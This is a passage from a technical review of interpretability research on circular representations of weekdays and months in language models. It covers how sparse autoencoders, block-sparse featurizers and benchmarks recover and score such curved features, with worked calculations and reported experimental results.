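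The two papers are compatible on the main point, because moving a day around the circle changes the answer whether later layers rotate the circle or first convert the day to a number. The interventions show that the plane carries information about which day it is, but not which algorithm uses that information.

### Why the circle has no natural axes

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to the text that models learn from. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the time between them, so January and March appear together about as often as May and July. If this holds exactly, each row of the co-occurrence table is the previous row shifted by one place, and the table's eigenvectors are waves around the year. These come in pairs, a cosine and a sine with the same frequency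 and equal eigenvalues, except for a constant and, when the number of items is even, the wave with the highest frequency. The pair with the lowest frequency produces the circle.

This is the degenerate case in which PCA has no basis for choosing axes, and it arises because no month is special in these statistics. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including a spherical arrangement of objects in the sky. The symmetry is only approximate in real text. For example, "May" is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of one of their analyses. They found that the months form a more regular circle in a language model's later layers if the context makes clear that "May" is a month.

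A method based on higher moments can sometimes find axes that PCA can't, because PCA uses only variances. ICA, for example, used the fourth moment to find the sides of the filled square. A short calculation shows why this doesn't work for days or months.

Place n points evenly around a unit circle. If x is the angle between a point and some direction in the plane, the point's coordinate along that direction is cos x. Two identities give its square and its fourth power:

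cos²x = 1/2 + (1/2) cos 2x

cos⁴x = 3/8 + (1/2) cos 2x + (1/8) cos 4x

Multiplying the n angles by a whole number k gives evenly spaced angles, whose cosines average to zero unless k is a multiple of n. In that case all the angles coincide, so their cosines don't cancel. For 7 or 12 points, neither 2 nor 4 is a multiple of n, so both cosine terms vanish when averaged over the points. The average square is therefore 1/2 and the average fourth power is 3/8 in every direction, exactly as for a full circle. This makes the excess kurtosis −1.5 in every direction, so a fourth-moment method cannot distinguish one direction from another.

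For four points, the cos 4x term survives. The average fourth power is then 3/8 + (1/8) cos 4x, where x is the angle from the chosen direction to any of the points. It is 1/2 along a line through two opposite points and 1/4 halfway between neighboring points:

| Evenly spaced points | Average square | Average fourth power | Lowest power whose average depends on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seasons | 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 4th |
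| 7 days | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7th |
| 12 months | 1/2 | 3/8 | 12th |
| Full circle | 1/2 | 3/8 | None |

The last column follows a general rule proved in *Gauss–Chebyshev Quadrature, S¹-Designs, and the Planar Minkowski Inverse Problem* (2026). Every polynomial of degree up to N − 1 has the same average over N evenly spaced points on a circle as over the full circle, but some polynomials of degree N do not.

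The higher moments are weak evidence in practice. For the seven days, the average seventh power varies only between −1/64 and 1/64. A method that ignores the sign of a direction, as most do, has to use the 14th power, whose average is about 0.2095, plus or minus only 0.0001. Even a little noise in the activations would hide that variation.

Four evenly spaced seasons form the same square as the four corners in the toy model, so their axes can be found, but which axes are found again depends on the objective. Kurtosis picks out the directions halfway between the seasons, and the sparsity penalty picks out the lines through the seasons. Under the definition from Engels and colleagues, the seasons are separable along the halfway directions and a mixture along the lines through the seasons, so they would not count as an irreducible two-dimensional feature.

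### Uneven days

The days in a real model are not perfectly spaced. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured angles of 44.3 to 59.8 degrees between consecutive days in Llama-3.1-8B. Even spacing would give 51.4 degrees. They also dispute that the positions between the days mean anything to the model. Any unevenness breaks the exact symmetry. According to *Finite-Defect Rigidity and the Minimum Spherical 4-Design on the Two-Sphere* (2026), the regular heptagon is the only arrangement of seven equally weighted points on a circle that matches the full circle in all moments up to the fourth.

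PCA and fourth-moment methods can therefore find some axes in the real weekday plane, but these needn't be meaningful. Suppose six of the days are at vertices of a regular heptagon, and Monday is 7 degrees from the seventh vertex, towards Tuesday. The gaps on either side of Monday are then 44.4 and 58.4 degrees, similar to the measured extremes. The variance in the plane ranges from about 0.48 to 0.52 depending on direction, and with enough data PCA will find the direction in which it is largest. That direction is about 48 degrees from the seventh vertex. If a builder had planted one axis through that vertex, PCA's axes would get a matching score of about 0.75, close to the worst possible, although they span the correct plane.

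The sample of text also affects which axes PCA returns. If the days are evenly spaced but Sunday occurs twice as often as each other day, the variance along Sunday's direction is 25% larger than the variance at right angles to it, so PCA returns an axis through Sunday. If a researcher instead writes the same number of prompts for each day, the two variances are equal and PCA no longer singles out that axis, even though the network's plane has not changed.

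### Planting the cosine and sine of the day

Now suppose that a builder wants a weekday circle in a synthetic benchmark whose planted features are all single directions. The obvious approach is to number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and plant two features, "cosine of day" and "sine of day":

x = cos(2πd/7) v₁ + sin(2πd/7) v₂

This produces the right activations, but a score that compares single directions then requires a method to recover v₁ and v₂ themselves. The first axis points at Monday only because the builder started counting there. Starting on another day gives the same seven points and an equally good pair of axes, but the matching score treats most of these pairs as errors:

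| Day numbered 0 | Turn relative to Monday | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.000 |
| Tuesday or Sunday | 51.4° | 0.782 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | 102.9° | 0.975 |
| Thursday or Friday | 154.3° | 0.901 |

A method that finds the plane exactly but starts the week on Sunday, as many calendars do, would lose more than a fifth of the score. The average score over the seven starting days is 0.902, almost the same as the 0.900 for an evenly filled circle and a random rotation. For months, starting in January, April, July or October gives the same axes up to order and sign, and starting in any other month gives a score of 0.866.

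If all days are equally common, we can't identify v₁ from the activations. The first feature does appear alone on Mondays, when the sine is zero, but the same is true of any other day if the calendar starts on that day. On Tuesdays, for example, the activation lies exactly along the first axis of a calendar that starts on Tuesday, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that calendar from one that starts on Monday.

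The labels also describe single features poorly. "Cosine of day" is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 on Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 on Thursday and Friday. It has no meaning without the matching sine, and it is never zero, so it is not sparse while the weekday feature is active. An SAE that allows only positive coefficients would need a separate atom for each sign, so four atoms for the two planted features. A builder can avoid these problems by planting the circle as one two-dimensional feature and comparing the recovered subspace with the span of v₁ and v₂.

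## Whether the weekday plane has seven preferred directions

Planting the weekdays as one two-dimensional feature treats every direction in the plane alike. This is appropriate if position on the circle is a continuous quantity, such as the time since the start of the week. But if a language model distinguishes only seven positions, the plane has seven preferred directions, and one atom per day describes it better than any pair of axes. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues argued that the weekdays are seven discrete states that happen to lie on a circle.

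### The case for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbors. To test whether anything could fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the weekday plane. The early phrases landed closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next day, as they should if the angle measures time. Their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought continuity would strengthen the case that the circle represents time.

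Stronger evidence comes from steering experiments, in which researchers change an activation while the model runs and record the effect on its output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

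Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than all the weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the steered answers strayed from the model's ordinary ones, which totaled 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines. In a reverse test, they started from a path through the ordinary answers and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the original curve with an R² of 0.77, whereas a straight line between the same two days reached 0.42.

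In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues likewise found that token probabilities changed smoothly when they steered Llama-3.1-8B from Wednesday to Thursday. They called the word "manifold", the usual term for such smooth curves and surfaces, "partly convention" and "partly hope". Researchers disagree about the arcs between the clusters of activations, but nobody disputes that the clusters exist. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an introduction by the interpretability company Goodfire to the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, describes seven clusters in a circle.

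### Sensitivity around the ring

Any closed curve through seven points has arcs between them, whether or not the model uses those arcs. Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted a curve in the same way and tested the arcs directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-2 XL. They steered at layer 2, at the weekday token, so that the change would pass through almost the whole network.

Their main measure is the Jacobian, a table that lists how fast each number at a late layer changes with each number at layer 2. The late layer is layer 28 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and layer 42 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. If J is the Jacobian and δ is a small change at layer 2, the late layer changes by about Jδ. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, summarizes the table in one number. It is large where small changes have large effects. Rotating the axes at either layer leaves the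 norm unchanged, so a pattern in it can't result from the choice of axes.

The test relies on earlier findings that the activations a network produces in practice tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, and that the boundaries between plateaus are sensitive. If the model has only seven weekday states, sensitivity should be low at the days and higher on the arcs between them.

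Gupta and colleagues computed the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the center, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." In Llama, it had seven clear minima, one at each day. The minima also continued outward beyond the ring, which gives the paper its title, *Spokes, not a Ring*. For each model, they then divided the sensitivity on the arcs by the sensitivity at the days:

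| Model | All directions (norm) | Along the ring | Toward or away from the center | Random direction perpendicular to the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The norm varies by only 12% in Llama, because it combines thousands of directions and very few of them point along the ring. Along the ring, the contrast is large in Llama and Mistral. In GPT-2 XL, it is weak along the ring and absent in the other directions, so the evidence for spokes comes mainly from two models.

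Gupta and colleagues found a matching result when they steered around the ring in equal steps. Llama's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase. The contrast grew as they measured the response at later layers, which suggests that it builds up inside the network rather than appearing only at the output.

A model might also show seven steps because it is about to print one of seven words. The test sentences make this unlikely, since weekday names receive only 2.1% of the next-token probability where Gupta and colleagues read the output, compared with 73.9% in the arithmetic questions. Gupta and colleagues also set the logits of 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) to minus infinity. The effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. It was strongest in tokens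 unrelated to weekdays, whose output vectors were no closer to those of the weekday names than a random token's. Weekday names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

### Why steering near the output is smoother

Gupta and colleagues reproduced both responses on the arithmetic questions: the staircase by steering the weekday token at layer 2, and the smooth response by steering the answer position at layer 28. They attribute the difference to the distance from the output. Little computation remains after layer 28, so changes in the activation translate almost directly into changes in the logits. A blend of the activations for "Monday" and "Tuesday" then produces a blend of the two probabilities, even if the model never uses such a blend itself.

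This reply weakens the steering evidence for a continuous circle. Wurgaft and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along a similar curve through the output probabilities. But this correlation is based on the average positions of the seven days, so a model that jumped from one day to the next could produce it too.

Choosing layer 2 also has a drawback, because that layer is close to the input, and the input has exactly seven weekday names. The network never received a word halfway between "Monday" and "Tuesday" in training, so it is not surprising that its later layers react strongly to such a halfway point. The early test mostly concerns the word the model has just read, while the late test concerns the answer it is about to give, and a model could hold seven discrete inputs and still represent graded answers.

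Gupta and colleagues also concede that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of natural activations, since the cause of the plateaus is unclear. They add that the high sensitivity between days could be specific to how they drew the curve, and that another route from Monday to Tuesday might be less sensitive.

### Text that might fall between the days

If the arcs have a meaning, some text should produce activations there. Time of day is the obvious candidate, given the shifts Engels and colleagues had seen. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. They reproduced the shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, and neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle measured time and each day's average corresponded to noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees from that average. Phrases unrelated to time,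 such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

Llama represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The main direction of clock-time variation is at 88 degrees to the plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lies outside it.

To test for a causal effect, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the hour that the model predicted. If the angle measures time, steering halfway to the next or previous day should change the prediction by about 12 hours. It changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took a step of the same length in the direction that separates late from early phrases, with its component along the ring removed. This moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is the strongest evidence that the angle does not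 measure time, because steering in a different direction did change the predicted hour on the same prompts.

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between two days, and read the layer-28 activation at the final period. As the preference weakened, activations moved toward the center along the spoke of one of the two days. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the center than at full preference for one day. When the preference was for the other day, 76–95% of activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

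Averaging over all these sentences could have misled the researchers, because the mean of two clusters lies between them even if no single activation does. They avoided this by analyzing the clusters separately. But the clusters separated cleanly only for days two or three apart and overlapped for neighboring days, so the test is least informative about the arcs that matter most to the continuous view.

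Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to fit the weekday plane and projected the rest onto it. At first the gaps between days looked full, because the typical scatter of a single day's activations was 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighboring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

To find the source of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays. This gave seven activations with identical preceding text, and they subtracted the average of the seven from each one. The scatter dropped to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. Context had mostly shifted the whole heptagon sideways and changed its size somewhat, without rotating it. The seven directions therefore keep nearly the same orientation from one context to another, as they must for any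 answer key based on them to work. The test only covers tokens that name a day, so it can't rule out intermediate states in text that refers to a day indirectly.

### Circles that take no part in the sum

A model can also contain a clear circle without using it in the computation that a researcher is studying. The word statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied are enough to produce a circle, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers weekday questions by adding ordinary numbers.

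The model does this addition in layer 18 at the last token, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a weekday circle at that token until layers 22–25. At layer 18 they found circles for numbers instead, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching these off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%.

The layer-28 steering experiments therefore acted after the model had already done the sum, which fits the explanation for their smoothness. Anyone who benchmarks a dictionary by its weekday directions also has to specify the layer and the token, because the same model may rely on those directions at one token and on number circles at another. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in a single model, so models may use the weekday circle differently in other tasks.

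### Scoring a dictionary with one atom per day

Suppose the seven-state view is right and a builder plants seven evenly spaced unit vectors in a plane, one for each day. Each sample that contains a weekday then lies along one of seven rays, so the samples determine the rays. The sparsity penalty also favors an SAE with one atom per day over one with two axes. A point at distance 1 from the center adds 1 to the penalty in the first case and about 1.27 on average in the second, even if negative coefficients are allowed. Bhalla and colleagues found atoms selective for individual days in several kinds of SAE trained on Llama.

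*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs could slightly lower their loss on an evenly filled circle by adding more atoms, each active on a shorter arc. If the points instead lie on seven fixed rays, seven atoms already describe them, so an eighth atom in the plane would not lower the loss.

Matching cosines day by day is therefore fair for a dictionary with one atom per day, but the evaluator should keep the signs. Seven is odd, so the direction opposite Monday falls exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. An evaluator that ignores signs would count an atom pointing there as a perfect match for Monday. The table compares three dictionaries that all span the planted plane exactly. The two-axis answer key has one axis through Monday, and scoring against it ignores signs, as MCC does. The scores against seven days divide by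 seven, so missing atoms lower a dictionary's score.

| Recovered directions | Two planted axes | Seven planted days, signs ignored | Seven planted days, signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven atoms, one on each day | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Seven atoms, each halfway between two days | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| Two perpendicular axes at any angle | 0.707 to 1.000 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.28 |

Only the last column separates the atoms on the days from the atoms between them, and by only 0.099. The range is narrow because no direction in the plane is more than 25.7 degrees from a day. In a real model, the atoms for the days may share a component that represents weekdays in general, which narrows the range further. If that component is as long as the circle's radius, the atoms between the days score 0.950. Subtracting the average of the seven days before scoring removes the shared component.

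The low scores in the last row are correct if the evaluator wants to read atoms one at a time, because neither axis stands for a day. If a method returns the plane as a single block, the evaluator still needs a subspace score.

Seven preferred directions still don't justify a two-axis answer key, because no two days are perpendicular. If a builder puts the first axis through Monday, the second falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, 12.9 degrees from Wednesday. Choosing Monday over another day is also still arbitrary.

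As in the toy model of colors and shapes, the rest of the network can determine preferred directions when the activations don't. Suppose a model's activations filled the weekday circle evenly, but its later layers mapped every position to the nearest day. No moment of the activations would favor a direction, but the Jacobian would still have seven minima, which would justify an answer key with one direction per day. Most synthetic benchmarks consist only of activations and have no later layers, so a builder who wants seven preferred directions has to put them into the data by planting seven points instead of a full circle.

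## Benchmarks with planted circles, spheres and other curved features

Two benchmarks from 2026 plant shapes such as circles and spheres alongside straight lines. Both come from researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators, and both score a method by how well it reconstructs the points of each planted shape. Rotating the axes inside a shape's subspace doesn't move those points, so a method that returns VQ instead of V gets the same score. The scores do depend on which atoms, and how many, the evaluator assigns to each shape.

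### Forty-eight shapes in 128 dimensions

The first benchmark appears in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* It has eight types of shape, each in six versions with different sizes or proportions:

| Shape | Numbers needed to locate a point on it | Dimensions of its subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Helix (a spiral staircase's handrail) | 1 | 3 |
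| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip (a ribbon loop with a half twist) | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring) | 2 | 4 |

The last column gives the number of axes a method needs. One angle locates a point on a circle, but a sum of fixed directions needs at least two directions to reach the whole circle.

Bhalla and colleagues centered each shape at the origin, scaled it to a typical radius of 1, and placed it in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they fit into the space without superposition. The theory of independent subspace analysis therefore comes closer to applying here than in SynthSAEBench.

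They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million samples. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, here between 3 and 25.

Their score is a restricted R², which they compute for each planted shape as follows:

1. Collect the samples that contain the shape, along with the shape's true contribution to each.
2. Pick the atom whose direction accounts for most of the variance in those contributions, remove that part, and repeat until there are n atoms.
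3. Decode with these n atoms only, using the coefficients that the SAE produced for the full sample.
4. Divide the squared error by the variance of the true contributions, and subtract the result from 1.

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the shape's average position scores 0. Bhalla and colleagues keep n within two of the subspace's dimension because the evaluator uses the planted shape to choose the atoms.

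This limit makes the score very different from the earlier ones. The fan of ten atoms spaced 18 degrees apart in the plane of a circle had a matching score of at least 0.988 and an overlap of 1. If only the nearest atom is active at each point, with either sign, the fan's restricted R² with two atoms is only 0.20, because those two respond to a fifth of the points. With all ten atoms, it is 0.99.

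### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a shape:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms, no larger than the dimension of the subspace, reconstructs every point of the shape.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own patch of the shape, and the patches hardly overlap. The fan of ten atoms is an example.
- **Dilution:** several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the shape. Many atoms take part, and no small group of them is enough.

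The SAE can have low reconstruction error in all three cases. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the atoms in a captured group as a coordinate system for the shape, though not the most natural one.

A theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace and the following hold:

- Some k atoms of the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
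- The absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error is at most λ at every point of the shape.

Under these conditions, an idealized decoder captures the shape with an error of the order of λ. The decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the atom that best fits what is left and then refits all the coefficients. The first condition concerns only the span, so the theorem applies equally to the planted axes of a plane and to axes turned by 45 degrees.

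For a plane, the condition requires cosines below 1/3, so any two atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart, even when signs are ignored. The plane can therefore hold at most two atoms, because three lines through a point in a plane can't all be more than 60 degrees apart. This means a dictionary that meets the condition can't tile the plane. The theorem also doesn't establish when training will produce such a dictionary.

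The theorem also doesn't match the SAEs in the experiment. Matching pursuit may use negative coefficients, but an SAE that keeps the largest few of its 512 coefficients will almost always keep positive ones. With positive coefficients, two perpendicular atoms can reach only a quarter of their plane, and they get an R² of 0.5 on a circle centered at the origin. Other pairs can do better, but never reach 0.75. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reach every point. An SAE of this kind therefore can't capture a centered circle in the strict sense, and a low score with two atoms doesn't prove that it has tiled the circle.

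In the experiment, the restricted R² peaked when the SAE kept about four atoms active per sample, the same as the number of shapes in a sample. Bhalla and colleagues describe the shapes as shattered across unrelated groups of atoms when fewer atoms are active, captured at intermediate numbers and diluted at higher ones. But the shapes can't be fully captured at the peak, because four shapes have about ten dimensions in total on average, and four active atoms are too few to give the exact position on each shape. The groups of atoms were easiest to tell apart with between 8 and 16 active atoms, which is closer to the number of dimensions in a sample.

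Bhalla and colleagues then applied the same score to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and collected activations for nine concepts, including days, years, colors, temperatures and ages. On average, the explained variance kept rising until the number of atoms allowed was well above the dimension of each shape. This is good evidence of dilution, because positive coefficients require only one extra atom per shape and so can't explain the result. Individual atoms responded to limited stretches of a shape. For years, some atoms carried information about the decade, and others were active for years ending in the same digit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that having many equally good bases and tilings could also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs.

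### Grouping atoms by when they are active

A real model has no planted shape to guide the choice of atoms, so an evaluator has to work out from the SAE which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail for both captured and tiled shapes. Two atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but unrelated atoms in a large space also have cosines near 0. Atoms that tile distant parts of a shape needn't point in similar directions either.

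They use the atoms' activity instead. For each sample, they record only whether each atom is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how much atoms i and j tend to be active together after accounting for all the other atoms, and it is zero if they have no direct link. A plain correlation doesn't distinguish a direct link from two atoms being active together only because both depend on a third.

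With only two atoms, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ log[(share with both active × share with neither) / (share with only the first × share with only the second)]

Suppose each atom is active in 2% of samples. If the two are independent, both are active in 0.04% of samples and J is 0. If they jointly span a plane and are both active in 1.8% of samples, J is 2.10. If they tile different parts of a circle and are both active in only 0.01% of samples, J is −0.35. Shattering is harder to detect than capture when atoms are rarely active, because such atoms are seldom active together even if they are independent.

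The signs of the couplings within a group also help identify the regime. They are mostly positive for capture, mostly negative for shattering and mixed for dilution. Clustering on the absolute values of J can find groups under capture or shattering. Groups are harder to find under dilution, so Bhalla and colleagues add a check that each group's coefficients vary in only a few directions. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the planted shapes even outside the capture regime.

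To compare measures on Llama, they took the top three atoms for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperature) and looked at the similarities between all nine. The Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Cosine similarities and correlations between coefficients did not.

This test is small and may be unfair to cosine clustering. Engels and colleagues linked each atom to its nearest neighbors, so atoms on opposite sides of the weekday circle could end up in one group through the atoms between them. With only three atoms per concept, most of those links are missing. Still, the result shows that a low cosine between two atoms is poor evidence that they belong to different features.

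When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless describe such grouping, done after training, as a workaround.

### A penalty that ignores the axes

Fel and colleagues build the groups into the training. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of a few atoms each, and every block is either on or off as a whole. Fel and colleagues derive this design from a simple model of how activations arise. Each block is off with probability 1 − π. If it is on, its coordinates z are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. Gaussian noise with variance σ² is added to the sum. The most probable code for an activation is then the one that minimizes

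½ × squared error + λ × number of active blocks, where λ = σ² log[(1 − π)/π × volume of the ball]

An active block adds λ to the penalty wherever the point lies within it. An ordinary sparsity penalty counts atoms instead, so it is twice as large for an exact two-atom description of a point on a circle as for a single nearby atom. Fel and colleagues therefore regard tiling as the predictable result of using the wrong penalty.

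Their argument from rotation supports the same design. Coordinates z and Qᵀz can describe the same point, so they should receive the same penalty. Since rotations can turn z into any other vector of the same length, the penalty on a feature should depend only on the length of z.

The two surveyors put the cabin at (3, 4) and (4.8, 1.4). Its distance from the origin is 5 on both maps, but the sum of its coordinates is 7 on the first and 6.2 on the second. Many SAEs penalize this sum, so the penalty depends on the direction of the north arrow.

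The argument doesn't determine which function of the length to use. Counting the blocks with non-zero length and adding up the lengths both satisfy it. The argument also depends on the feature having no preferred axes. The data did determine the sides of the filled square in the toy model, so a penalty that ignores rotation would discard useful information there.

Fel and colleagues tested three variants. All three decode by multiplying each block's coordinates by its atoms and adding up the results, but they compute the coordinates differently:

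- The vanilla variant has a freely trained encoder and keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate lists.
- The Grassmannian variant also keeps the k longest, but the atoms in each block have to be perpendicular and of unit length, and the encoder reuses them. Its coordinates are the dot products of the activation with those atoms, multiplied by one learned number.
- The group lasso variant has a free encoder too. It shortens every block by a learned amount, removes blocks that reach zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the lengths.

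The shortening step leaves the direction within the block unchanged. Shortening (3, 4) by 1 gives (2.4, 3.2), which points to the same cabin bearing. An ordinary SAE penalty tends to shrink each coordinate separately, which would give (2, 3), about 3 degrees off.

Rotating the axes inside a block does not change any of the three training objectives. The cosine matching score would therefore be unsuitable for these methods even when they work perfectly.

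None of the variants applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A ReLU on each coordinate would confine a block to a cone, the set of points that its atoms can reach with positive coefficients. For two perpendicular atoms the cone is a quarter of the plane, and for three an eighth of the space. A centered circle or sphere would lose half its variance, because the ReLU removes the negative half of every coordinate. The ReLU would also make the choice of axes matter again, since rotating them moves the cone and changes which points the block can represent.

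### Scoring a block against single atoms

The second benchmark has 128 planted features in 128 dimensions. Half are lines, and half are curved shapes of the types in the table above. Their subspaces have nearly 240 dimensions in total, so this time the features are in superposition. Each sample again contains four features, and there is no noise.

To score a method, Fel and colleagues match each planted feature to the block whose activity best predicts whether the feature is present. They decode with that block alone and calculate R² against the feature's true contribution, using only samples that contain the feature. The score is the average R² over the planted features. An SAE has no blocks, so they choose the best-fitting atoms instead, using as many as the feature has dimensions.

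For comparison, they computed the score of an oracle that knows which features are active and which subspaces they occupy. They also tested two recent methods by other researchers, both as published and with modifications:

| Method | R² as published | R² after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse variants | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
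| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE also uses groups of coordinates, but its encoder applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Fel and colleagues removed the ReLU and selected whole blocks by length, which raised the score to 0.85. They made both changes together, so the increase can't be attributed to removing the ReLU alone. MFA assumes that each activation belongs to a single region, so it can't represent a sum of four features. Its score rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues kept its subspaces but summed their contributions, as block methods do.

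This R² is stricter than a subspace score in one respect, because it also tests the encoder. Suppose a three-dimensional block in a Grassmannian variant matches its planted subspace exactly. Three other features are also active, and each leaks on average 3/128 of its squared length into the block. The total leakage is about 7%, so the block scores about 0.93 even though every principal angle is zero. The block variants may therefore have found the subspaces more accurately than their scores suggest.

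### Whether the comparison is fair to SAEs

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave the SAE several advantages. They used the planted feature to pick the SAE's atoms, while a block had to qualify through its activity, an advantage they acknowledge. The SAE could also use negative coefficients because it was the vanilla variant with one-dimensional blocks, so the cone problem doesn't explain its low score. They reported each method's best result from a range of settings.

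The limit on the number of atoms puts the SAE at a disadvantage. As the fan of ten atoms showed, a dictionary can describe a circle almost perfectly and still score 0.20 when only two atoms count. The comparison is a fair test of whether one unit of the dictionary contains the feature, but a much weaker test of whether the dictionary as a whole preserves the feature's shape.

The data also suit the block methods. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that every SAE design makes assumptions about the geometry of concepts that limit which concepts it can detect. Here, the builders planted a sparse sum of low-dimensional subspaces, which is exactly what block methods assume. Yet half the planted features were lines, which suit an ordinary SAE. If the SAE had recovered all the lines perfectly, its overall average of 0.53 would mean that the curved shapes averaged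 only 0.06, less than even the fan would get. The SAE probably had trouble with some of the lines too, but the average alone can't confirm this.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made the comparison fairer on a similar benchmark. They trained an SAE with as many parameters as a Grassmannian featurizer, then used two methods to group its atoms by their activity after training. They also made a second data set in which some features tend to occur together:

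| Method | Mean R², independent features | Mean R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, atoms not grouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On independent features, grouping the SAE's atoms closed about 70% of the gap between the SAE and the blocks. Much of the SAE's apparent failure was therefore that it didn't indicate which atoms belong together. Grouping helped less on correlated features, because atoms for different features were often active together. The blocks still scored higher in both cases. Their score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 or more in the original paper, which reported the best result from many settings.

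Splitting a feature between blocks can also lower their scores, even if the subspace is recovered well. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some features split between two nearly perpendicular blocks. If each block takes a different axis of a circle, each scores about 0.5, although together they span the plane exactly. The number of blocks made no difference, and the same feature could split in one training run and stay whole in another. They reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete to be active, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90.

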